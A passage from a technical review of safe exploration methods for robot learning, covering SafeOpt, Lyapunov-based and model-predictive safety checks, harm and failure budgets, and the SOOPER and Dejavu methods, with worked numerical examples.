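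In *ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) say that methods of this type have learned safely on real systems from little data, but are hard to use with controllers that have more than a few parameters. A neural network with thousands of weights far exceeds that number.

### How exploration gets trapped

SafeOpt can only expand its safe set from the settings it starts with. Suppose the arm's mounting shakes dangerously during shoves at 0.7 to 0.9 metres per second, but not during slower or faster ones. Starting from 0.5, the robot can expand its safe set only to just below 0.7. A shove at 1.4 would be safe, but no test below 0.7 can show that. Sui and colleagues explain that this limit applies to any algorithm with the same information, so they compare SafeOpt with the best setting it can safely reach, not the best overall.

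Too much caution can trap the robot even without such a gap. Suppose the engineers double $L$ twice, to 600, and the arm's speed can change only in steps of 0.05 metres per second. Each step then needs 30 centimetres of clearance beyond the limit. On the table with friction of 0.2, the robot never tries a speed above 1.25 metres per second, so the puck never reaches the target.

### When the machine keeps moving

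In SafeOpt, each test starts afresh, whereas for a balancing robot, each push determines the lean from which the next one starts. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* extends the approach to an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Robots with continuous motion need other ways to check that they can recover.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the policy reduces this quantity at every step within a region bounded by one of the function's contour lines, the robot can't leave the region and eventually reaches the goal. A policy's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it brings the robot to the goal.

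For the balancing robot, the square of the lean can serve as the Lyapunov function. If the top-heavy robot's motor can push no harder than 1, and we ignore the bumps in the floor, a full push changes a lean of $x$ degrees to $1.5x - 1$. This is less than $x$ only if $x$ is below 2, so once the robot leans more than 2 degrees, it will fall whatever it does.

The engineers don't know these numbers exactly, so they have to check the worst dynamics within the error band. If $a$ could be as high as 1.6 and $b$ as low as 0.8, the lean is certain to shrink only where $1.6x - 0.8 < x$, or below 1.33 degrees. The robot can explore inside that range by ruling out any action that could take it outside, then choosing the remaining actions whose effects are most uncertain. If the data narrow the error band so that the worst values are 1.52 and 0.98, the safe range grows to 1.88 degrees.

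This method requires a starting policy that keeps the robot stable in some small region, a suitable Lyapunov function, limits on how sharply the dynamics can change, and an error band that contains the true dynamics. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, there is a high probability that the estimated stable region lies inside the true one and that no experiment takes the robot out of the true region.

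They tested it on a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region was larger, the policy performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. But to speed up learning, they replaced the theoretical value of $\beta$ with 2, a value that gives high confidence for each state separately, not for all of them together. The method also checks a grid of states, which for a robot with four state variables and 100 points per variable has 100 million points.

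*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) avoids that grid by checking only the path ahead. At each step, its controller, SafeMPC, looks for a short sequence of actions that would bring the machine back to a known safe region under any dynamics within the error band. It carries out the first action and stores the rest as a *return trajectory*. If it can't find a new sequence at the next step, it follows the stored one. Once the machine is back in the safe region, a simple backup controller can keep it there. For a self-driving car, that region might be the middle of the lane at low speed.

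The return has to be short because prediction errors accumulate. If each one-step prediction could be wrong by $e$, and a difference between two states can grow by a factor of $L$ per step, the error after $H$ steps could be as large as

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{H-1}).$$

For the top-heavy robot with no corrections, $L$ is 1.5. An error of 0.01 degrees per step could grow to 0.13 degrees after five steps and 1.13 degrees after ten, which is most of the safe range. Planning corrections into the return slows this growth.

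SafeMPC requires an approximate physical model, a limit on how irregular that model's error can be, and a safe region with a backup controller that keeps the machine inside it. Given these, the machine stays within its limits throughout its operation with a chosen probability. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a region and controller are difficult to find for machines in general. They tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum. In a longer version of the paper, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) added a learning task in which a cart balances a pole.

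The *predictive safety filter*, which Wabersich and Zeilinger published in 2021, uses the same kind of check to supervise any policy. The policy proposes an action $u_{\text{policy}}$, and the filter solves

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to a verified safe path existing after } u.$$

If the proposed action passes the check, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that passes. Suppose the balancing robot leans 1 degree, and an exploration policy proposes no push, to see how fast the lean grows. In the worst case, the lean would reach 1.6 degrees, beyond the safe range of 1.33. The filter would add a corrective push of about 0.33, just enough to keep the worst case inside the range.

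A filter is attractive for a policy trained in simulation because engineers can add it without retraining anything. Much like SafeMPC, it still requires a model with reliable error limits and a safe place to finish. The guarantee covers safety but not learning. As and colleagues warn that filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad. In the balancing example, the filter changes the very action chosen as a test, and nothing requires it to find an equally informative replacement.

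The evidence for the Lyapunov method and SafeMPC comes from simulated machines with a few state variables. It shows that the methods work when their assumptions roughly hold, but not how often those assumptions hold on a real robot. In a related approach, a trained network predicts whether each action is safe. As and colleagues mention successful demonstrations of this approach on hardware, but the network has to learn what is dangerous from examples.

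### Exploring up to the edge

As and colleagues designed ActSafe to keep learning as well as stay safe. It resembles OpAx, which plans optimistically to reach situations where its model is uncertain, but adds a pessimistic safety check. In each episode, ActSafe chooses the policy $\pi$ by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\left[\sum_t \lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f'} C(\pi, f') \le d.$$

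Here $f$ and $f'$ can be any dynamics within the error band, $C$ is the expected total cost of an episode, and $d$ is the highest cost that engineers allow. ActSafe can be optimistic about how informative a policy will be, but it must assume the worst-case cost. As the error band shrinks, more policies pass the check. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe stops exploring for its own sake and pursues the task.

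The safe set now contains policies instead of states, so ActSafe can work with neural networks. Engineers must supply at least one policy that is already safe, perhaps from a simulator or demonstrations. If the error band is reliable, with high probability every episode's expected cost stays within $d$, and the final policy is close to the best that ActSafe can safely reach. The bound on expected cost limits average harm, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot never enters a dangerous state.

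In ten episodes with a simulated pendulum, ActSafe caused no safety violations, while OpAx and a version of ActSafe without the pessimistic check both did. However, ActSafe's final policy earned less reward than theirs. For harder tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks. They first let the robot collect data for 200,000 steps without any safety requirement, because randomly initialised networks can't predict what is dangerous. After that, ActSafe still violated the limits, but much less than the other methods. On a real robot, the initial data would have to be collected in a protected area or come from a different source.

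ActSafe also needs someone to return the robot to its starting position after each episode. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement for a machine with known dynamics in unknown surroundings, such as a car among unmapped obstacles. The car drives only to places it can safely reach and safely return from.

When the dynamics are unknown, the robot can't be sure of reaching the place it wants to investigate. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) therefore have the robot choose a plan that is safe under all plausible dynamics and reaches an uncertain state under at least one of them. The robot learns something even if it ends up elsewhere, as with OpAx's optimistic plans.

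The SageDynX algorithm explores only as much as the task requires. It calculates the highest reward that any plausible dynamics would allow and the reward that it can already guarantee. Once the two are close, further exploration could add little reward, so the robot stops exploring. Until then, the robot always has a safe way back but doesn't have to use it. In simulations of a racing car and of a drone following a heart-shaped path, SageDynX lost about a tenth as much performance as an approach that explored first and did the task afterwards. Planning each set of actions for the car took about 32 milliseconds.

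The proof assumes that the noise never exceeds a known limit and that the robot can steer between any two points in its initial safe region. Prajapat and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how much data any such method needs. For one common kernel with a smoothness setting of 2.5, the bound contains the factor

$$\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)^{n/2.5},$$

where $B$ measures how complicated the dynamics may be, $\epsilon$ is the accuracy required and $n$ is the number of state variables. If $B/\epsilon$ is 10, the factor is about 250 for the six-variable drone and about $10^{21}$ for the arm and puck with their 52 variables. Robots that complex therefore need stronger assumptions, such as equations of motion with only a few unknowns.

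Work from 2026 mostly reduces the computation needed for safety checks. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws many possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe under all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics. The proof requires far more samples than are needed in practice. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) speeds up the Gaussian process and uses it in a version of SafeMPC that seeks out uncertain states. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a safety layer corrects the actions of an uncertainty-seeking explorer, much as a predictive filter would.

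*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the method of expanding safe sets to robots whose motion is partly random. Its version for continuous states still checks that the robot can arrive safely but relaxes the requirement that it can return safely. This makes the problem easier to solve but removes some of the protection that would have kept the rover out of the pit.

### What the robot can't learn from inside

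The safe set may exclude the most informative experiment. Sometimes this only slows learning. For example, a robot confined to shoves at 0.5 metres per second needs 16 shoves to learn as much about friction as it would from one at 1 metre per second. Expanding the safe set avoids most of this delay, because after the first slow shove the set already includes 0.91 metres per second, and a shove at that speed is about 11 times as informative as one at 0.5.

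Expanding the safe set also uses up experiments. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands in every direction, including those where a better setting has already been ruled out. The paper's method expands only towards settings that might be the best. If reaching the target requires a shove to the right, for example, there is little point in finding out how hard the arm can safely shove to the left.

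A robot restricted to safe exploration can't learn some things, however long it explores. For example, a car whose safe set excludes skidding can't measure the full grip of its tyres. In Sui and colleagues' tests on random functions, an algorithm with no safety limit found better settings than any safe method could have reached, though it also tested unsafe ones. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports a similar restriction for SOOPER, which converges to the best policy safely reachable from its starting policy.

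Engineers can often make such an experiment recoverable by changing where it takes place. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a driver who learns to handle snow by going slowly to a wide open space and pushing the car's limits there. A skid that would be dangerous on a narrow road then delays the driver by only a few seconds. Similarly, engineers can turn the puck to face 3 metres of open table, or hang a walking robot from a loose safety rope. They can also give the robot a second safe starting point. If they verify that the arm's mounting is steady at 1.2 metres per second, the robot can explore higher speeds from there without testing the lower speeds that make the mounting shake.

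## Limiting expected harm with a budget

A safe set divides states into those the robot may visit and those it may not. This is stricter than necessary if engineers can accept minor damage, such as a scuffed bumper. A *harm budget* allows some damage in each trial but limits the expected total.

They usually state the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the robot receives a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and training looks for the policy that solves

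$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. SPiDR and ActSafe both use limits of this kind. Because cost and reward are separate, a policy that breaks the budget is ruled out however much reward it earns.

Engineers still have to decide how much each kind of damage counts against the budget. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues measure the harm of a remote-controlled car hitting an obstacle by the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at twice the speed counts as four times the harm.

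### Averages and rare accidents

The budget limits the average harm per episode, so it permits a rare severe event. With $d = 10$, a policy may cause harm of 5 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 500 in the other, because the average is 9.95. This policy satisfies the constraint just as well as one that causes harm of 9.95 in every episode.

To limit the risk of injury separately, engineers might assign a harm score of 1 to any episode in which the robot hits a person and 0 to every other episode. The expected score is then the probability of hitting someone in an episode, and a budget of 0.001 limits that probability to one in a thousand.

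Discounting also gives less weight to harm that comes later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 300 steps into an episode counts about 5% as much as the same collision at the start.

### Handing over in time

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, uses two policies on the real machine. One explores to learn and earn reward, and the other is a cautious fallback, perhaps trained in a simulator, that can take over at any step. The fallback must keep expected harm within the budget when it runs alone from the start of an episode.

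Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come. The forecast assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback for the rest of the episode. The exploring policy may act only if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau}_{\text{cost so far}} \;+\; \gamma^t \underbrace{Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{forecast}} \;<\; d.$$

Suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 10, and the robot has already used 4. A forecast of 5 gives a total of 9, so the robot takes the action. A forecast of 7 gives 11, so the fallback takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

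The exploring policy doesn't have to be safe by itself. It can drive the car closer to an obstacle than the fallback ever would, as long as the fallback could still finish the episode within the budget. A robot that has used little of its budget can explore more freely than one that has already had a collision.

### The penalty for uncertainty

The forecast should assume the worst dynamics that are still plausible, but finding those dynamics for a neural network model is too hard. SOOPER instead predicts the motion with the model's average and adds a penalty for uncertainty to every step's cost:

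$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the model's epistemic uncertainty about the next state. Wendl and colleagues proved that if $\lambda$ is large enough, this forecast is at least as high as the worst-case forecast. SPiDR's penalty for disagreement between simulators works similarly, but SOOPER's uncertainty shrinks as real data arrive.

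The set of permitted behaviour grows as the robot collects data, because the penalty shrinks. The forecast of 7 might consist of an expected cost of 3 and a penalty of 4. With more data from nearby, the penalty might fall to 1. This lowers the forecast to 4 and the total to 8, so the robot may take an action it previously had to refuse.

The value of $\lambda$ that the proof requires can be very large. For a machine with six state variables and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula contains a factor of about 340, apart from the terms for the size of the costs, the noise and the width of the error band. In experiments, the researchers treated $\lambda$ as a tunable setting. When they raised it for a simulated cart that swings up a pole, the cart met its limit more consistently and lost little performance.

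### Why simulated episodes end at handover

SOOPER trains the exploring policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. Whenever a simulated action would trigger the fallback, the episode ends and the exploring policy receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that point.

If the fallback would earn 20 from the current state by taking a longer route, the exploring policy gets 20 for triggering a handover. If another route would earn 50 without a handover, training favours that route. The exploring policy therefore learns to stay within the budget without ever receiving the cost directly, so engineers can use ordinary reinforcement learning instead of a special method for constrained problems.

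When Wendl and colleagues left out the step that ends the episodes, the exploring policies for the cart and a simulated race car kept choosing harmful behaviour and never learned to rely less on the fallback. With the step included, the policies handed over to the fallback less often as training went on.

Like SOMBRL, SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. In a problem with a budget, the bonus leads the robot to collect data in unrewarding areas when doing so could make a rewarding route available, much as SafeOpt tests settings that could enlarge its safe set. SOOPER explores while doing the task, whereas ActSafe explores before starting it.

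### What the theorems guarantee

Wendl and colleagues' first theorem, on safety, assumes normally distributed noise, smooth dynamics of limited complexity, an error band that contains the true dynamics, and a fallback that is safe. Under these conditions, the expected cost of every episode stays within $d$, with a probability chosen in advance.

The proof appears to have a gap when the motion is noisy. It compares the expected total harm at handover with the forecast one step earlier, which averages over good and bad luck. But the robot hands over after bad luck and may continue exploring after good luck. In the example with a budget of 10, the forecast of 5 could be the average of two equally likely outcomes, 1 and 9. After bad luck, the robot hands over with an expected total of 13. The expected total after good luck is 5, so the rule permits more exploration, which could raise it to almost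 10. The overall average would then be about 11.5, which exceeds the budget even though every action passed the check.

This can't happen if the motion has no noise. If there is noise, engineers could set the rule's budget below the one they need to keep by the most that noise can add in a single step. The uncertainty penalty also provides some margin early in learning, but that margin shrinks as the model improves.

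The second theorem concerns performance. If $J(\pi_n)$ is the expected reward in episode $n$ and $J(\pi^*)$ is the best possible within the budget, then after $N$ episodes the total loss satisfies

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n)\big) \;\lesssim\; \Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much $N$ episodes can teach the robot about its dynamics. If $\Gamma$ hardly grows, the average loss per episode falls to a tenth after 100 times as many episodes. ActSafe's guarantee covers only its final policy, so it allows very poor performance during exploration. SOOPER's bound counts those episodes too. But $\Gamma$ usually does grow, and the bound implies that the average loss shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. That is plausible for very smooth dynamics but not for rough ones.

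### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained each fallback with SPiDR on altered dynamics, then let SOOPER learn on the correct ones. Most alterations were parameter errors, such as a longer pole or weaker motors. For the race car, the altered dynamics left out tyre forces, a structural error like the one in SPiDR's own test.

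SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, its final performance matched or beat every other method that stayed within the budget. The comparison included SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and two standard methods that don't guarantee safety during learning. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, even though the theorem doesn't cover that kind of noise.

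Another test showed that the fallback helps a robot learn as well as keeping it safe. A simulated robot had to find a target half as wide as the one its fallback had trained on. With a fallback that only braked, the robot stayed safe but learned more slowly. When the exploring policy started from scratch instead of from the trained fallback, it failed to learn the task in 200 episodes.

The researchers tested SOOPER on real hardware, a fast remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its motors and in the cameras that tracked it. The fallback came from a simple physics simulator. Across five random seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the fallback's reward and met the cost limit throughout learning. It also improved while staying within the limit when the fallback came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

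This is some of the best evidence that a robot can explore on hardware within a budget. However, it comes from one small car, and the measured costs are averages over the five repetitions. Because the cost depends on the energy of each collision, the car may have touched a tyre and still met the limit.

### Testing a policy on another policy's data

SOOPER checks at every step whether the exploring policy may continue. A factory operator might prefer to know whether a new policy is safe before it controls the machine. Tangri and Calliess's test, Dejavu, checks this beforehand using recordings of an older policy.

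It relies on *importance weighting*. Suppose the current policy pushes a box gently 90% of the time and hard 10% of the time, and a new policy would do each half the time. Gentle pushes have an average harm score of 1 and hard ones 4. In 1,000 recorded pushes, about 900 are gentle and 100 are hard, so the current policy's average harm score is 1.3.

To estimate the new policy's cost, Dejavu multiplies each recorded cost by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the current policy's probability. Gentle pushes get a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and hard ones a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The estimate is

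$$\frac{900 \times 0.56 \times 1 + 100 \times 5 \times 4}{1{,}000} \approx 2.5,$$

which is what the new policy would cost if it made half its pushes gently and half hard. The calculation doesn't use the simulator's dynamics anywhere, which is why the guarantee survives a poor simulator.

In an episode with many steps, the weight at each step is the product of the individual weights so far. Ten hard pushes would have a weight of nearly 10 million and ten gentle ones a weight of about 0.003, so a few unusual recordings could dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalize new policies during training for departing from the current one. They also cap the product at about 2.7. In the example, the weight of even one hard push exceeds that cap, so this new policy is too big a change to test all at once.

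The cap on the weights can make a policy's expected harm look lower than it is. The guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cap, which was only roughly true in the experiments.

### A test that engineers can check at any time

An estimate below the limit could be due to chance, so Dejavu also needs a statistical test. With an ordinary test, engineers choose the amount of data in advance. If they instead check the result every day and stop as soon as it is favourable, each check adds another chance of approving an unsafe policy.

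Dejavu avoids this with a betting game. A gambler starts with capital $K_0 = 1$ and bets on every recorded episode that the new policy's average cost is below the limit. With costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big),$$

where $m$ is the limit, $Y_n$ is the weighted cost of episode $n$, and $\lambda_n$ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier episodes. If $m = 0.5$ and $\lambda_n = 1$, an episode that costs 0.2 multiplies the capital by 1.3, and one that costs 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

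If the true average cost is at or above the limit, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.0375$, the target is about 27, which the capital would reach after 13 episodes with a cost of 0.2 each. Engineers can check the capital after every batch of recordings and approve the policy the first time it reaches the target.

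In practice, a test can need far more data. In one of Tangri and Calliess's tasks, a simulated runner has a cost limit of 5, while the largest possible weighted cost is about 272. After scaling, the limit is 0.018, and the largest bet that Dejavu allows gains less than 1% per episode. Even if every recorded episode had zero cost, it would take about 350 episodes of 1,000 steps for the capital to reach 27.

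### One allowance for every future update

A robot that receives regular updates needs many tests, and their risks add up. If each test has a 0.0375 chance of approving an unsafe policy, two tests can use up a total allowance of 0.075. The simplest schedule that never runs out gives test number $k$, counting from zero, a share of

$$\frac{0.075}{(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

The shares are 0.0375, 0.0125, 0.00625, 0.00375 and so on, and they never add up to more than 0.075, however many tests there are. Tangri and Calliess set aside another 0.025 for the possibility that the first policy is unsafe. The chance that the robot ever runs an unsafe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is above the limit, is then at most 10%.

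Smaller shares require more data, but the amount grows only logarithmically, roughly as $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so the fourth test needs about 70% more data than the first, although its share is a tenth as large.

Dejavu does better than this simple schedule in two ways. When a policy fails, the next one can use the same recordings. When a policy passes, its test's share goes to the next test. The total allowance still holds, because only the first unsafe policy to be approved counts against it, and a test that approved a safe policy hasn't used up its share. During a long run of successes, the share settles near 0.05 instead of shrinking towards zero.

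These features improve on *high-confidence policy improvement*, a 2015 method that also tests new policies on an older policy's recordings. The amount of data for each test must be fixed in advance, and the method's guarantee covers only one test at a time. If the allowed risk is 7.5% per test, the guarantee permits a total risk of up to 75% after ten tests.

### How Dejavu performed

Tangri and Calliess used three tasks, each with one simulator for training and another in place of the real world. They ran each method with 20 random seeds per task.

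| Task | Harm that costs 1 per step | Changes in the "real" version |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | Motors 10–30% stronger, body up to 10% lighter, damping up to 20% lower |
| Moving to a target | Entering a hazard zone or reaching a wall | Motors 10–30% stronger, damping 10–35% lower, commands one step late |
| Crossing a frozen lake | Stepping on an icy tile | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

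Dejavu kept its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, SPiDR and high-confidence policy improvement. High-confidence policy improvement hardly improved on the initial policy. CPO, which trained directly in the "real" version, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

The comparison with SPiDR isn't entirely even. Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million "real" steps for the runner, while SPiDR's official count was zero. But the researchers tuned SPiDR's penalty by trying several values in the "real" version and didn't count those trials. Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a 10% limit on unsafe deployments. Even if none had included an unsafe deployment, the true rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

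Dejavu has not yet been tested on hardware. At 20 actions a second, 9.6 million steps would take more than five days of continuous running. That may be acceptable in a factory, where the current policy is running anyway and recording it adds no risk. However, the guarantee requires independent episodes and dynamics that never change, and these conditions are hard to meet on a machine that wears out.

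### What the recordings can't show

Reweighting can't test actions that the current policy never takes, and in practice a little randomness in the policy doesn't change that. If an arm pushes at 0.5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.05, a push at 1.4 metres per second is possible in theory, but it is 18 standard deviations away, so no recording will ever contain one.

Dejavu can make behaviour that the current policy already shows more frequent. If the policy pushes hard 1% of the time and each approved update doubles that share, it will pass 50% after six updates. If the policy never pushes hard, doubling has no effect, so someone has to introduce the first hard pushes another way.

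If the current policy's expected harm is well below the limit, a harm budget lets engineers explore by adding a few hard pushes, provided that a cautious estimate of the new total is still within the limit. The old recordings can't supply that estimate, so engineers need other evidence, such as a forecast like SOOPER's or tests in a padded area. Testing on old data therefore makes deliberate exploration less frequent but doesn't replace it.

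### Budgets counted in failures

Sometimes it is more natural to count failures than to add up harm. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) considers how to find a machine's best setting in $T$ tests when at most $B$ of them may fail. One example is an industrial drill, where engineers may break a few drill bits while learning how to drill faster.

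If the budget allows a few failures, the arm with the shaking mounting can test speeds that SafeOpt could not reach. It can try 1.2 metres per second, which is above the speeds that cause the shaking, and may find that the mounting is steady again. If the mounting still shakes, the test uses up one of the allowed failures.

Marco and colleagues' method adjusts its caution after every test. The probability of safety it requires starts at 10%, falls gradually towards 1% while tests succeed, and rises towards 99% after a failure. The rise is larger when fewer failures are left in the budget. With a budget of $B = 10$ failures over $T = 100$ tests, a failure on the first test raises the requirement only to about 18%. A failure that leaves room for just one more raises it to almost 99%.

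Above 50%, the method tests only settings that meet the requirement. Below that, it may try settings far from any known safe one, but it still prefers those that seem likely to be safe. Once the budget is used up, it accepts only settings with an estimated 99% chance of safety. Even then, if 50 tests remained and each had a 1% risk of failure, there would be a 39% chance of at least one more failure.

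On a standard test function with six variables, the method averaged 90 safe tests out of a possible 100, compared with 61 and 68 for two methods that ignored how many failures were left. It also found better settings than they did. On a harder function with ten variables, it averaged only 28 safe tests, so it can't usually have completed all 100 within its budget of 10 failures. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, with 15 failures allowed in 100 tests, it found a better controller than the other two methods did.

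Another approach is to eliminate dangerous actions one by one. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) proved that a robot choosing from a fixed list of actions can discard every unsafe one after a limited expected number of unsafe trials. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) extended this to machines that move between states.

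The simplest version discards an action the first time it causes damage. If unsafe action $a$ causes damage with probability $\mu_a$, the expected number of unsafe trials is at most

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

For three unsafe actions with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, that is $2 + 10 + 100 = 112$ trials. The robot is damaged only three times, once per action. Most of the trials go to the least dangerous action, because it looks safe the longest.

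For machines with states, Castellano and colleagues also mark an action as unsafe if it could lead to a state where every action is unsafe. Their learned policy has to satisfy a stricter condition than an average:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t D_t \le M\Big) = 1,$$

where $D_t$ is 1 if damage occurs at step $t$ and $M$ is the most damage allowed. This rules out the policy that costs 500 in one episode out of 100, however good its average is. The condition doesn't apply while the robot is learning, since it has to cause damage to find out what does.

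Castellano and colleagues' algorithm finds all the unsafe actions in a finite expected number of trials, but it must be able to try any action in any state on request. For 1,000 states with four actions each, where damage can take up to five steps to appear and every possible transition has a probability of at least 10%, the bound on the expected number is about 2 million trials. They acknowledge that the bound is loose, but the method still suits small problems better than robots with dozens of continuous variables.

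On a real machine, almost any action has some chance of causing damage, so a robot that discards each action after one accident could eventually discard them all. For robots choosing from a fixed list of actions, Castellano and colleagues instead propose tolerating a small damage probability $\mu$ and discarding an action only when the evidence shows that its damage probability is higher. If the tolerance is 1% and the robot may wrongly discard at most 5% of the actions with a damage probability below 0.5%, an action just over the tolerance could take about 1,500 trials to discard and would cause damage about 15 times during them.

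Whether a better controller justifies 15 failures depends on the machine. If the controller is worth 3,000 over the robot's life, the failures must cost less than 200 each on average. Someone can reset a fallen pole in a minute, and Lupu and colleagues repaired their small robot's broken leg in ten minutes. A single fall by a humanoid could cost more than the better controller is worth.

A failure budget counts a dropped box and a crushed hand as one failure each. It is therefore suitable only where engineers could accept the worst single failure that might happen, however low the average harm. Marco and colleagues don't recommend their method for self-driving cars, where one failure could kill someone and the budget has to be zero.

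## When the safety guarantee rests on a wrong assumption

Premise 5 is that engineers can bound the harm their experiments do. But they use a model to calculate that bound, and they run the experiments because they doubt their model of the robot.

The bound doesn't have to rest on the same model. Instead of the sliding formula, SafeOpt uses an error band assumed to contain the true clearance and an assumed limit on how fast the clearance can shrink as the shove gets faster. Either assumption can be wrong, and SafeOpt cannot detect this. A 99% safety guarantee holds only if the assumptions do. If engineers think there is a 90% chance that they hold, the guarantee supports only about an 89% probability of safety. Tightening the guarantee to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, because nearly all the remaining risk is that the assumptions are wrong.

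### What engineers can check

Most of the guarantees for safe exploration draw on the same few assumptions, and engineers can test some of them on the machine.

| Assumption | What engineers can check on the machine |
|---|---|
| The error band contains the true dynamics | Whether it has done so in the states the robot has visited |
| The smoothness constant is large enough | Only whether it is too small, since one steep change refutes it but no amount of data proves it |
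| The starting or fallback policy is safe | Its average harm from its usual starting states, by running it |
| Every episode begins from a proper reset | The starting position, by measuring it each time |
| The dynamics don't change | Whether they have changed since an earlier test, by repeating that test |

SOOPER's safety theorem needs all five. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, it also needs separate known limits on how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the cost can change.

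Dejavu needs fewer assumptions, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the simulator. Its weakest assumption is that no recording's weight reaches the cap. If that is true, the weights at each step average exactly 1. Tangri and Calliess point out that engineers can therefore check the assumption by computing the average after capping. A result clearly below 1 shows that capping makes the new policy look less harmful than it is.

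Apart from the check on resets, these checks mostly cover places the robot has already been. Exploration takes it somewhere else.

### A fallback from the doubted simulator

The objection is hardest to answer when the fallback policy comes from the simulator. Wendl and colleagues describe what makes such a policy safe. Engineers take the simulator's prediction $\mu_0$ and a limit $u$ on how far the real next state can be from it,

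$$|f(s,a) - \mu_0(s,a)| \le u(s,a),$$

and train a policy that stays within budget under every $f$ that satisfies this. The policy is safe on the real machine if $u$ is large enough. But $u$ is the size of the sim-to-real gap, which the simulator can't supply.

Suppose the simulator models the steadier of the two balancing robots, but the real robot is the top-heavy one. The exploring policy uses a gain of 1, and the engineers choose a gentler fallback with a gain of 0.4. The fallback works in the simulator, but switching to it on the real robot makes the robot tip over.

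Measuring the gap beforehand might not have helped. With a gain of 1, the simulated and real next leans are identical apart from noise, so an estimate of $u$ from recordings of the exploring policy would be about zero. With a gain of 0.4, the simulated and real next leans differ by 30% of the current lean.

### SafeOpt in theory and in use

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on $\beta$, the number of standard deviations in the error band. Fiedler, Menn, Kreisköther and Trimpe found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation replaced the theoretical $\beta$ with a convenient constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. The theoretical value is

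$$\beta_t = \lVert f\rVert_k + (\text{a term for the noise}),$$

where $\lVert f\rVert_k$ is the function's *norm*, a measure of how large and how irregular it is by the standards of the chosen kernel. For a function with a norm of 10, $\beta$ must be at least 10, so a band with $\beta = 2$ is at most a fifth as wide as the theory requires.

To find out whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran several versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each. They also tested LoSBO, their replacement for SafeOpt. They scored final performance on a scale where 0% is a setting right at the safety limit and 100% is the best setting.

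| Version | Never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
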